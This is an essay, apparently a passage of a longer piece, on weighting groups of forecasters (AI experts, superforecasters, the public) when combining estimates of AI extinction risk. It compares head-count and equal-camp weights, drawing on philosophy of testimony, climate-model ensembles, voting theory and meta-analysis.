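Changing the weights shifts every figure by less than one percentage point. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. On some measures, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for an AI system that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts.

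The topics that the institute describes for this wave do not include extinction, and the impact scale is a poor substitute. It ranks technologies by the size of their effects, so a forecaster who expects an enormous benefit and one who expects a disaster could both choose level 10. Forecasters could therefore agree on the scale and still have the sort of disagreement about extinction that appeared in 2022.

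The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included the catastrophe question that nearly matched the tournament's. The experts' medians alone don't show how much the weights matter, but the Forecasting Research Institute also reports them under different assumptions about AI progress. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. That fivefold difference is larger than the effect of any change of weights described so far, so a merged estimate depends heavily on what the respondents believe about AI progress up to 2030.

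A tenth wave, in June and July, covered the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts and superforecasters again often agree. In both groups, the median forecast is that American users would value a month of access to AI chatbots at about $450 in 2026.

### Does the public get a vote?

LEAP also surveys a third group, about 1,400 members of the American public, many of whom had taken part in the institute's earlier research. If every panellist counts equally, the public gets 78% of the weight, the experts 19% and the superforecasters 3%.

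For example, on the ninth wave's question about a smaller AI disaster by 2050, the public's median was 35%, far below the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%. To show the effect, the table uses each group's median to represent the group, along with the groups' sizes in the overall panel.

| Who is eligible | Head count | Equal camps |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and superforecasters | 63% | 66% |
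| Experts, superforecasters and the public | 41% | 56% |

Averaging log odds gives almost the same figures. With only the experts and superforecasters included, the choice of weights changes the estimate by three points. Adding the public lowers the estimate that counts every respondent by 22 points. A median of all the individual answers would depend just as much on the public, since it would have to lie between the 50th and 64th percentiles of the public's forecasts.

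This particular head count is hard to justify. Murphy and colleagues pay a member of the public $8 per survey and an expert about $167, so they can hire 20 members of the public for the price of one expert. If they had hired twice as many members of the public, the head-count estimate would be lower still. Few people who favour counting every respondent would accept that result. They would want to count only people with relevant knowledge or a good forecasting record. That restriction is sensible, but it requires a judgement about groups before the counting starts.

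A forecasting record also doesn't separate the public neatly from everyone else. Murphy and colleagues could match 832 of the public panellists to their results on earlier short-range questions, and classed the better half as "high-accuracy". If that were the bar for inclusion, 416 members of the public would qualify, more than all the experts combined. If they answered the disaster question like the rest of the public, the head-count estimate would be 49%. A stricter cut-off would admit fewer of them and move the estimate back towards 63%.

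Equal-camp weighting limits the effect of a large public sample, because the public gets a third of the weight whether it has 1,400 members or 14. Somebody still has to decide whether the public counts as a camp, and counting it as one lowers the estimate by ten points.

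## The case for giving each camp one voice

The case for weighting camps equally depends on how much each extra member improves a camp's estimate. If members tend to be wrong in the same way, a camp of 88 is hardly more accurate than a camp of 29, and there is little reason to give it three times the weight. Those are the numbers of superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so equal weighting makes one AI expert count as much as three superforecasters. That can look unfair to individuals, but the case for it doesn't require AI experts to forecast three times as well, which nobody claims.

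### Mistakes that members share

Part of a forecaster's error is shared across their camp, perhaps because its members trained in the same way, read the same sources or talk to the same colleagues. The remainder is individual and unrelated to anyone else's error. Averaging many forecasts from one camp shrinks the individual error but leaves the shared error unchanged.

Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts, one shared with their camp and one individual, and each part has a variance of 1 on the log-odds scale. The average of ten members then has an error variance of 1 + 1/10, or 1.1. Adding ninety more members of the same camp reduces it by only 8%, to 1.01. Adding ten people from another camp instead, whose shared error is just as large but unrelated, and averaging the two camps reduces it to 0.55. When camps are large and their shared errors are equally large and unrelated, weighting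 the camps equally is very close to optimal. A formula linking correlation to weight covers the less extreme cases.

Philosophers have studied the same problem in ordinary testimony. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts and is tempted to count how many others side with each. One expert might be a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are just as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing from them.

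Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of two probabilities, that of the experts' believing H if it is true and that of their believing it if it is false. For two experts the ratio splits into two factors:

P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) ÷ P(Y | X, not H)]

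The first factor is the value of X's opinion alone. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y copies X 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right. That could happen because Y reached the view independently, or because Y examined X's reasons and would probably have noticed a flaw.

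He also denies that a novice may assume independence until someone proves otherwise. Two people in the same field might never influence each other and still have learned from the same third person, and he thinks this is extremely common. This is probably the part of his argument most relevant to AI forecasts, where outright gurus are rare but influential reports and arguments circulate widely.

Other philosophers dispute how far the argument goes. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that his formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people who rely on others seldom do so blindly, an objection Barnett sets out in detail in *Belief Dependence* (2019). Suppose that Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he double-checks it first, the answer is more likely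 to be right than an unchecked one. If he only satisfies himself that Beth is good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is. If he copies without any thought, he is being irrational, and we can ignore him for that reason without a special rule about dependence. On this view, an AI researcher who adopts a colleague's argument after testing it would add some support to the camp's position.

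Barnett accepts much of this but keeps the rule. He argues that agreement counts only if an observer could not have predicted it in advance. Chad's answer adds nothing to Beth's if he was bound to agree with her, but it counts if his checking might have led him to a different answer.

Barnett's main example is about working out the sex of a chicken. Dawn judges by its head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says the chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Barnett concludes that an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions were always going to agree with one another, even if they had never met. So members of a camp can count as one voice without copying anybody, if they all apply the same method to the same facts.

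Most real groups fall between full independence and complete copying. In Barnett's arithmetic, if a person who is right five times out of six makes a claim, we can be 83% confident in it. When a second, equally reliable person agrees, our confidence rises to 96% if the two are independent, stays at 83% if one always copies the other, and ends up somewhere in between if one sometimes copies.

No forecasting camp is as uniform as the strut-watchers, but disagreement within a camp doesn't prove that its members have independent information. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if it lands on six, and copies her otherwise. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but it is worthless to someone who has seen Beth's. Forecasters' answers might likewise vary at random around a view they all took from the same source. Polling more of them would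 measure that view more precisely but wouldn't bring the average any closer to the truth.

Detecting shared error requires checking whether a camp's members miss in the same direction when questions resolve. Both camps in the tournament underestimated AI progress, which hints at such error. Some of the error was common to both camps, so changing the weights between them cannot remove that part.

### One vote for each climate institution

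Climate scientists face a similar choice when they combine projections from many computer models. RealClimate, a blog on climate science, calls the usual approach in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports "model democracy", in which every model gets the same weight. This is a problem because some research centres submit several versions of one model. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) add in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that even separate centres share literature, evaluation data and sections of code.

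In *Is Institutional Democracy a Good Proxy for Model Independence?*, Leduc, Laprise and colleagues (2016) tested whether climate models from the same centre resemble each other. They used only models from centres that had contributed more than one to CMIP3, an international archive of climate projections. For each pair of models, they measured how much the projections of future regional climate differed and how similar the errors in reproducing the present climate were. They then compared how well the two measures identified models from the same centre.

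Differences between models from the same centre affected their projections more than their simulation of the observed climate. Leduc's team used the centres to identify agreements that might come only from similar construction and so shouldn't raise confidence. They proposed discarding these agreements unless there was evidence that the models were independent, which the centres generally hadn't provided. To prevent overconfidence, they proposed replacing model democracy with "institutional democracy", which bases weights on institutions instead of models.

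In their later review, Abramowitz and colleagues, who include Leduc, recommend one model per institution as the best general-purpose choice. In the next archive, CMIP5, this approach had come reasonably close to more elaborate corrections for dependence. They recommend it on the condition that analysts remove near-copies from different institutions and keep several models from one institution if these differ substantially.

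This is good support for discounting forecasts with a known common origin before anyone has measured their correlation, but weaker support for giving each profession one vote. A modelling centre's versions often share actual code, whereas the tournament's AI experts came from many universities, companies and think tanks. The finding about projections also weakens the case for one vote each, because two models can look alike when tested on today's climate and still disagree about the future. Climate scientists can also test a weighting scheme on data they didn't use to build it, which is impossible for forecasts of human extinction. Abramowitz's team advises against using any weighting without such a test, since it may do more harm than good.

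### When ignoring some votes helps

Giving a large camp one voice discards information about how many people agreed. In *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, Kao and Couzin (2019) studied the effect of this loss in a mathematical model of animal groups, such as fish schools, that choose between a right and a wrong option. Each subgroup decides by majority vote, and a second majority vote then counts each subgroup's decision equally.

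If individuals judge independently and are right more than half the time, splitting them into subgroups that each cast one vote makes the group less accurate. When nine voters are split into three subgroups of three and five of the nine favour option A, option B still wins if its four supporters form two-to-one majorities in two subgroups. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a direct vote is right 73.3% of the time and the two-stage vote 71.6%. For equal subgroups, Kao and Couzin find that the loss is greatest when the number of subgroups is close to the square root of the group's size.

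The result changes when judgements are correlated. In the main example, each of 51 animals follows one of two cues. Each has a 60% chance of using a cue that it samples for itself, which is right 65% of the time. Otherwise it uses a cue that is the same for all of them and right only half the time. In a large group, the animals that follow the common cue vote as a block and usually decide the outcome.

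With these settings, a single animal is right 59% of the time and a group of five nearly 62%, but all 51 voting together are right only about 53% of the time. In the best division into subgroups that Kao and Couzin found, six animals have a vote each and the other 45 share one. That raises the whole group's accuracy to about 58%, the same as an undivided group of about 18.

Reducing 45 votes to one therefore recovers much of the lost accuracy, although the group still does slightly worse than a single animal. If the subgroups must be equal in size, the best number of them is about the square root of the group's size, which is also the number that does the most harm when judgements are independent. Dividing a group into camps without knowing how correlated its members are could therefore make the result better or worse.

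The model fits the forecasting problem only loosely. Kao and Couzin count votes for one of two options, so the votes of a subgroup's minority are lost, whereas a camp's average still reflects its dissenters. Their misleading cue also reaches the whole group, while the argument for equal camps assumes each camp has its own. Kao and Couzin note that nobody yet understands how such local correlations interact with the division into subgroups.

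### Who turned up for the tournament

Another reason to ignore camp sizes is that they often reflect accidents of recruitment. The tournament's organisers contacted existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. They still found it hard to recruit experts who would commit to months of forecasting, and they warn in their report that those who signed up are not a representative sample of their fields.

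Then 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This was probably because superforecasters had already made time for long tournaments, while for most experts this was an unusual commitment on top of a job. These circumstances have little to do with who is right about AI.

Drop-out on this scale can noticeably change an estimate that counts every respondent. Two camps that start with 100 members each and lose members at these rates end up with 81 and 49, so the first camp's weight rises from 50% to 62%. With the tournament's median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100, the estimate based on the weighted average of the camps' log odds falls from 1.07% to 0.83%, even though no one has changed their forecast.

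Equal-camp weighting removes this effect of drop-out, but the experts who remain may still be unrepresentative. Those who stayed for months may be unusually open to strange ideas or unusually worried about AI. If that makes their average log odds too high, about a quarter of the error enters the merged estimate under a head count, compared with half under equal weighting. The people who are hardest to recruit are the most likely to form a small, unrepresentative camp, and equal weighting gives such a camp more weight than a head count does.

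According to the tournament report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so many of the experts had probably heard the same arguments, and perhaps met the same people.

The 42% attendance figure does not show that the experts share an error. People who already worry about AI have a reason to go to such meetups, so their views may have led them to attend. A community can also share a correct belief. The figure covers all 80 experts, including those in climate and nuclear risk, and most of them had never attended. Comparing attendees' forecasts with those of the other experts would show whether the two groups disagree, but not which of them is mistaken.

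Even if the figure reflects shared error, it is an awkward argument for equal weights in this tournament, because it suggests that the experts hold fewer independent opinions than their number implies, yet equal weighting doubles the AI experts' share. A supporter of equal weights has to show that superforecasters share errors to a similar degree. Superforecasters may well do so, since they are a small community with similar methods, but the meetup question couldn't detect that.

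Both camps also had the same background reading on AI risk, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. Such examples can strongly influence people without firm views. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one way of presenting the question and about 1 in 15 million with another. Experts and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but any pull towards 5% from the reading would have affected both camps.

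### Different kinds of knowledge

Superforecasters have been well calibrated, at least on short-range questions, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. AI experts know more about how the systems work and which technical obstacles are real. Counting every respondent can leave either camp with almost no influence on the estimate, since AI experts are the smaller camp in the tournament and superforecasters are the smaller camp in LEAP.

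There is a formal reason to include both camps. Barnett shows that if two people have complementary skills and rarely make the same mistake, their agreement can be even stronger evidence than agreement between independent people. For example, two people who are each right five times out of six, but never wrong together, are certain to be right whenever they agree. Agreement between superforecasters and AI experts, which occurs on many of LEAP's questions, is therefore probably stronger evidence than the same agreement within one camp.

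Averaging is less clearly the right way to use what each camp knows when the camps disagree. In an invented example, extinction requires AI to escape human control and then to kill everyone. The AI experts put the chance of escape at 20% and the chance that everyone is then killed at 15%, which gives 3% overall. The superforecasters say 4% and 10%, which gives 0.4%. If the experts are the better judges of control and the superforecasters are the better judges of what would follow, the best estimate is 20% × 10%, or 2%.

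Averaging the camps' totals in log odds gives 1.1% with equal weights and 0.66% with the tournament's head-count weights. Equal weighting comes closer to the best estimate here, but only because the experts happen to be the better judges of the step on which the camps differ most. If the superforecasters were better judges of control and the experts were better judges of what follows, the best estimate would be 4% × 15%, or 0.6%, and head-count weighting would come closer. The camps' different knowledge is a good reason to consult both, preferably on the steps each understands best, but it doesn't by itself make their totals equally good.

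### A large consensus and a small fringe

One objection to giving each camp one voice is that it creates false balance. Suppose 95 geologists put the chance of an eruption at 1%, and five followers of a self-taught forecaster put it at 50%. Averaging log odds gives 1.3% if every respondent counts equally and 9.1% if each camp does. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives 3.5% and 25.5%. Any small group with an extreme view could therefore have a large effect on the estimate if it were recognised as a camp.

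Supporters of equal weights can reply that the size of a majority matters only if its members reached their view independently. If all 95 geologists rely on one reading from a faulty instrument, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that reading. Goldman similarly argues that when experts are divided, a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

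But this reply fails even when a majority has only a little independence. Suppose that its members follow just three independent lines of reasoning, the fringe follows one, and each line is right five times out of six. The odds in favour of the majority are 5³ to 5, or 25 to 1, even if thousands of people merely repeat those three lines. Goldman himself allows that a novice may be right to side with the majority when nearly all experts agree, because scientists have some incentive to criticise one another. Agreement may also come from the evidence. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that climate models may converge because they have become accurate, and that it would then be a mistake to discount them for being similar.

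The fringe camp may also be the one whose members form their opinions less independently. Goldman, for example, wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he assumes that creationists rely more heavily on their opinion leaders. Weighting the two camps equally would still give creationists half the total weight.

Independence also doesn't make a camp reliable. Dawn's judgment deserves as much weight as that of millions of strut-watchers only because her method is as good as theirs. Suppose instead that the strut method were right 95% of the time and hers 90%, and that the two methods erred independently. If the strut-watchers said the chicken was male and Dawn said it was female, an onlooker should be 68% confident that it is male. Equal weighting is appropriate only for camps with roughly equal claims to accuracy.

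In the tournament, the objection is weak against weighting superforecasters and AI experts equally. Neither group is a fringe, and superforecasters and specialists scored almost the same on the questions that have resolved so far. The objection is stronger if an analyst also treats the nine climate experts as a separate camp on extinction from AI, because each of them would then count nearly ten times as much as a superforecaster on a subject outside their field.

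## The case for counting every respondent

The argument for weighting camps equally depends on members of a camp sharing errors. If forecasters' errors are independent and all forecasters are about equally accurate, the best rule is to count every forecaster equally. With independent errors, the merged estimate has the smallest error variance when each camp's weight is proportional to n_g/σ_g², where n_g is the number of forecasters in the camp and σ_g² is the error variance of a single member. If σ_g² is the same in every camp, each camp's weight is proportional to its number of members.

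Superforecasters and specialists scored about equally well in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gives some support to the assumption of equal accuracy. On the questions resolved so far, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. But the medians did not clearly beat a simple extension of past trends, so the benefit of pooling more people is limited.

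### What equal camps cost when errors are independent

Let each forecaster's error have variance σ². A head count of the tournament's 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts then has an error variance of σ²/117, or 0.0085σ². With equal camps it is

¼ × (σ²/88 + σ²/29) = 0.0115σ²,

which is 34% higher. The equal-camp estimate is only as accurate as a head count of 87 people, so the analyst has in effect thrown away 30 of the 117 forecasts. It is even slightly less accurate than the average of the 88 superforecasters alone. This happens whenever one of two camps is more than three times the size of the other: the noise from overweighting the small camp then outweighs the benefit of including it.

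If forecasters' errors are independent, weighting the groups equally is best only if a single AI expert's error variance is a third of a superforecaster's, and nobody claims that it is.

Weighting the camps equally raises the variance by 34%, but the typical error grows with the square root of the variance, so it rises by only 16%. In the tournament's public data, the middle 90% of nonzero answers on extinction from AI by 2100 run from about one in a million to 37%. If the answers follow a bell curve in log odds, that range implies a standard deviation of about 4. If all of this spread is independent error, the merged odds would typically be off by a factor of 1.45 under a head count and 1.53 with equal camps. Switching between the two rules changes the merged odds by a factor of 1.7, so the extra noise matters fairly little compared with that shift.

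The same figures allow a rough check on independence. If both camps had the same expected answer and differed only through individual errors of this size, the odds implied by their medians would typically differ by a factor of about three. The actual factor is eight, which would occur by chance about one time in twenty. This result is only suggestive because the bell curve is an approximation.

Forecasts of AI progress provide more direct evidence of shared error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and some results fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' forecasts were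 still too low. Counting every respondent in a pool made up mostly of superforecasters would have left more error that year than weighting the two groups equally.

Even machines that work separately can make similar errors. Georgiou (2015) notes in *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* that well-trained classifiers tend to make similar predictions, although each produces its estimates on its own. He gives this as one reason combination rules that assume independence have done only moderately well in practice.

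### Direct votes and votes by group

A result about juries also favours counting everyone directly. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem concerns voters who choose independently between a right and a wrong option. If each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. In 1989 Philip Boland showed that, under these conditions, a direct majority vote is more likely to be right than a majority of group majorities. Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, proved the same for any number of layers of equally sized groups.

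The harm comes from letting a minority win, as with the nine voters split into three subgroups. That minority can be small. When 81 voters form nine groups of nine, 25 can win if five of them are in each of five groups.

Kao and Couzin also tested a version of their animal-group model in which each subgroup's decision counted in proportion to its size. When individuals judged independently, this generally preserved more information than giving every subgroup one vote. So even when people have to vote by group, there is a case for weighting each group by its size.

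The case for counting every respondent depends on turnout and the groups' relative accuracy as well as on independence. In one of Böttcher and Kernell's examples, two groups of good judges have low turnout, with three voters each, while a group of bad judges has five. If the good judges are right 90% of the time and the bad ones 10%, a direct vote of all eleven is right about 68% of the time, and a majority of the three group decisions is right about 95% of the time. Turnout in the tournament was similarly uneven, as about half the experts dropped out but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. However, the example depends on one group being much worse than the others, and worse than a coin toss. The tournament's groups had nearly equal scores, so there is no sign of this there.

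Boland's result is mainly an argument against taking the median of camp medians, because a camp's average, unlike a group's vote, still reflects its dissenters' views. For averages, the disadvantage of weighting camps equally is the extra variance calculated above, which comes entirely from the difference in the camps' sizes.

### Splitting a camp and packing a camp

Weighting camps equally requires a list of camps, which the forecasts don't determine. Splitting a camp in two doubles its influence relative to every other camp, even if no one's forecast changes.

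The tournament's expert categories show how much splitting experts into groups can change the combined estimate. The table starts with 88 superforecasters and 75 experts of all kinds who answered the question on extinction from AI by 2100. To isolate the effect of splitting, every group of experts is assumed to have the AI experts' median of 3%, and the estimates are combined by averaging log odds.

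| How the analyst divides the experts | Experts' total weight | Equal-camp estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One camp | 50% | 1.07% |
| AI; all others | 67% | 1.5% |
| AI; general existential risk; all others | 75% | 1.8% |
| AI; general existential risk; biological; nuclear; climate | 83% | 2.1% |

The equal-camp estimate doubles from the top row to the bottom, though no one changes a forecast. A head count gives 0.99% in every row. Someone who preferred a lower number could instead split the superforecasters, for instance into those who earned the label in the original government-sponsored tournament and those who earned it on a public forecasting site. If the AI experts are the only other camp and both halves have the same median, this split lowers the equal-camp estimate from 1.07% to 0.76%.

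Voting theorists have studied a closely related problem. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He also nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11 because the two friends had split their supporters.

He calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a given outsider wins or whether some member of the set wins. Plurality voting fails this test, as his classmates found out. The Borda count, in which candidates score a point for each candidate ranked below them, can fail in the opposite direction, when a candidate gains from having a similar but slightly less popular one in the race.

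Tideman's clones are candidates rather than voters, so the idea needs adapting. A natural version for forecasts is that dividing a camp into parts with the same average should leave the merged estimate unchanged. Head-count weighting passes this test, but equal-camp weighting gives the divided camp more influence, much as the Borda count can favor a side that runs clones. Passing one such test doesn't make a rule good, though. Tideman finds that the alternative vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate in rounds, is independent of clones, and he still thinks it has serious shortcomings.

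Supporters of weighting camps equally fairly respond that anyone can move a head count by recruiting more people who agree with them. If the tournament had recruited another 59 AI experts with the same views as the first 29, the head-count estimate would have risen from 0.64% to 1.07%, while the equal-camp estimate would not have changed. LEAP's large public sample has a similar effect on a head count of that panel.

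No rule based only on camp sizes can resist manipulation through both splitting and recruitment. Let f(n) be the influence of a camp with n members. If splitting a camp of 2n people in half doesn't change their total influence, f(2n) must equal 2f(n). If doubling a camp of n people with like-minded recruits doesn't change its influence, f(2n) must equal f(n). Both can be true only if f(n) is zero. A better rule needs more information, such as how closely the members' errors are related.

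Surveys of language models illustrate the dilemma. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. Many of these models are presumably closely related, and adding another to the survey takes very little effort.

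If an analyst added the models to the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts, ignored the difference in the questions, and assigned every model a forecast of 10%, counting each model as a respondent would raise the log-odds estimate from 0.64% to 4.2%. Treating all the models as one camp alongside the superforecasters and the experts, with equal weight for each camp, would give 2.3%. But if each developer counted as a camp, the models would get 33 of 35 votes and the estimate would be 8.9%, so equal weighting would give them more influence than counting every respondent.

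Weighting camps equally also offers little protection against recruits whose views differ from those of the camp they join. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50% before the event. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5%. The wording and date differed somewhat, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also likely to be more worried than most.

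Adding a hundred people who forecast 50% would raise the tournament's head-count estimate from 0.64% to 6.2%. If an organiser classed them as AI experts, the equal-camp estimate would rise from 1.07% to 4.0%, because they would dominate the smaller camp. The equal-camp rule caps each camp's weight, but someone still has to control who is admitted to each camp.

### Disagreement inside the camps

Members of the same camp also disagree widely. In the tournament's public data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts differ by only a factor of eight.

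The AI experts agree with one another somewhat more. Apart from two much lower answers, their forecasts range from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Most of the 15 general existential-risk experts' forecasts are within one or two orders of magnitude of each other. For extinction by 2030, however, the AI experts' forecasts span about ten orders of magnitude, while the two camps' medians differ by a factor of 200.

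A range depends only on the highest and lowest answers, and few forecasters can have had much reason to choose one in a trillion over one in a billion. The standard deviation, roughly 4 in log odds, is a more stable measure and supports the same conclusion. With that much spread, the difference between the groups accounts for only about 5% of the variance in individual answers. A randomly chosen AI expert would give a higher probability than a randomly chosen superforecaster only about 64% of the time.

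A person's camp is a poor guide to their view. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 10% is much closer to a typical AI expert than to another superforecaster who puts it at one in a billion. Yet weighting the camps equally gives the AI expert three times the weight of either superforecaster. It is reasonable to question whether a label that predicts people's opinions so poorly should decide how much those opinions count.

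Equal weighting would be worse if respondents were grouped by opinion, with the worried in one camp and the sceptical in another. The estimate would fall midway between the two views however many people held each, and it would depend on where the analyst drew the line between them.

Wide disagreement within groups doesn't by itself justify counting every respondent equally, because averaging reduces individual errors but not an error the whole group shares. Suppose each forecaster's individual error has a standard deviation of 4, and each group also has a shared error with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the other group's. The shared error accounts for only 6% of the variance of one forecaster's error. Averaging 88 superforecasters cuts the individual variance from 16 to 0.18 but leaves the shared variance at 1, so the shared error accounts for 85% of the variance of the average.

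An error that is barely noticeable among individuals can therefore decide which rule is better. With these numbers, the merged estimate has an error variance of 0.76 under a head count and 0.68 with equal camps. The two rules tie when the shared error has a standard deviation of about 0.6, equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in the odds. The head count is more accurate if the bias shared within each camp is typically smaller than that, and equal weighting is more accurate if it is larger. A factor of 1.8 is small for a question on which the camps differ by a factor of eight, so it is hard to be confident in the head count here.

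### How many judgments does a head count avoid?

The remaining argument is that counting every respondent leaves less to the analyst's discretion, because it doesn't require sorting people into groups, which can be hard. In the tournament, two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

When four groups are weighted equally, a respondent's weight depends on which group the analysts put them in. An AI expert has 1/116 of the total weight. The same person would have had 1/64, nearly twice as much, if the analysts had put them among the general existential-risk experts. Counting every respondent equally gives them 1/163 in either case.

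The choice of whom to invite is much harder to avoid. Replacing the tournament's mix of respondents with LEAP's, for instance, more than triples the head-count estimate. A recruitment target has the same effect as a weighting decision. In a head count, whoever sends the invitations makes that decision, and readers of the final figure may not know that anyone made it.

Making the decision at that stage still has an advantage, because organisers set their targets before they see any forecasts. An analyst who defines the camps afterwards can try several divisions and keep the one that gives the result they prefer. The advantage is limited, because organisers can often guess which groups will be more worried, and an analyst who counts every respondent can still decide afterwards whether to include the climate experts. A team that prefers to weight camps equally can also avoid most of the problem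 by naming the camps in advance. LEAP's four categories of expert, for example, were part of its recruitment plan.

A head count is easiest to defend when the respondents come from one population defined in advance. The 2023 survey approached AI researchers as a single group, and 1,321 of them answered its extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares its audience with these respondents. Counting them equally describes the opinion of the researchers who replied and, if non-response did not distort the sample too badly, the opinion of the field. The tournament had three superforecasters for every AI expert, a ratio that does not reflect any such population, so the only justification for a head count there is that each extra forecaster adds enough independent information.

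## Weights between the two extremes

A simple model turns the split between shared and individual error into a weight for each camp. Suppose each forecast, in log odds, is the sum of three parts:

forecast = truth + camp's shared error + individual error

"Truth" here means the log odds that someone who had all the available evidence and made no mistakes would give. The shared error has variance τ² across camps, and the individual error has variance σ² across people. We assume for now that all these errors are independent and average zero, and that τ² and σ² are the same for every camp.

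Averaging the n_g members of camp g reduces only the individual part, so the camp's average has an error variance of

V_g = τ² + σ²/n_g

If the first of two camps gets weight W and the second 1 − W, the merged estimate has an error variance of W²V_1 + (1 − W)²V_2. Setting the derivative to zero gives W·V_1 = (1 − W)·V_2, so each camp's best weight is inversely proportional to its variance. The same holds for any number of camps:

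W_g ∝ 1/(τ² + σ²/n_g)

When τ² = 0, each group's weight is n_g/σ², which is proportional to its number of respondents. When τ² is much larger than σ²/n_g, the weights are nearly equal.

Medical statisticians use the same formula in random-effects meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which each trial's weight is 1/(s² + τ²), where s is the trial's standard error and τ² is the variance of the true effect from trial to trial. Here, each camp takes the place of a trial, and s² = σ²/n_g. The interpretation of τ² differs a little. A drug may really work better in one trial's patients than in another's, but the camps are all estimating one probability, so τ² measures their mistakes.

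### How little correlation it takes

The within-camp correlation, ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), is the share of a single forecaster's error variance that comes from the shared error. In terms of ρ, a camp's weight is proportional to

n_g/(1 + (n_g − 1)ρ)

This is the camp's effective number of forecasters, the number of independent forecasters who would together be as accurate as the whole camp. The table applies it to the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The last column combines the two groups' median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 (0.38% and 3%) in log odds.

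| ρ | Effective superforecasters | Effective AI experts | Superforecasters' weight | Merged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 29 | 75% | 0.64% |
| 0.01 | 47 | 23 | 67% | 0.75% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 12 | 58% | 0.92% |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 54% | 0.98% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 52% | 1.03% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.07% |

A correlation of 0.05 removes about 70% of the extra weight that a head count gives the larger camp. The 59 additional superforecasters then add only as much weight as about four independent ones would. A camp of any size counts as at most 1/ρ independent forecasters, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is 20. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same limit for experts who are equally accurate and equally correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent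 Sources*, described such upper bounds as "remarkably low".

Whether a correlation of 0.05 is plausible depends on how large a shared error it implies. Individual answers in the tournament have a standard deviation of about 4 in log odds. If individual errors are that large, ρ = 0.05 corresponds to a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.92, or a factor of 2.5 in the odds. The factor is 1.5 for ρ = 0.01 and 7.4 for ρ = 0.2. It would be surprising if a profession's typical bias about human extinction were smaller than a factor of 1.5, so the top row looks hard to defend.

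The compromise also makes the result depend less on how many people were recruited from each group. Replacing the tournament's mix of superforecasters and experts with LEAP's raises the head-count estimate from 0.64% to 2.2%, but raises the estimate at ρ = 0.05 only from 0.92% to 1.2%. If LEAP's members of the public are also included, they get 37% of the weight at ρ = 0.05, compared with 78% by head count.

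### Weights for an unknown correlation

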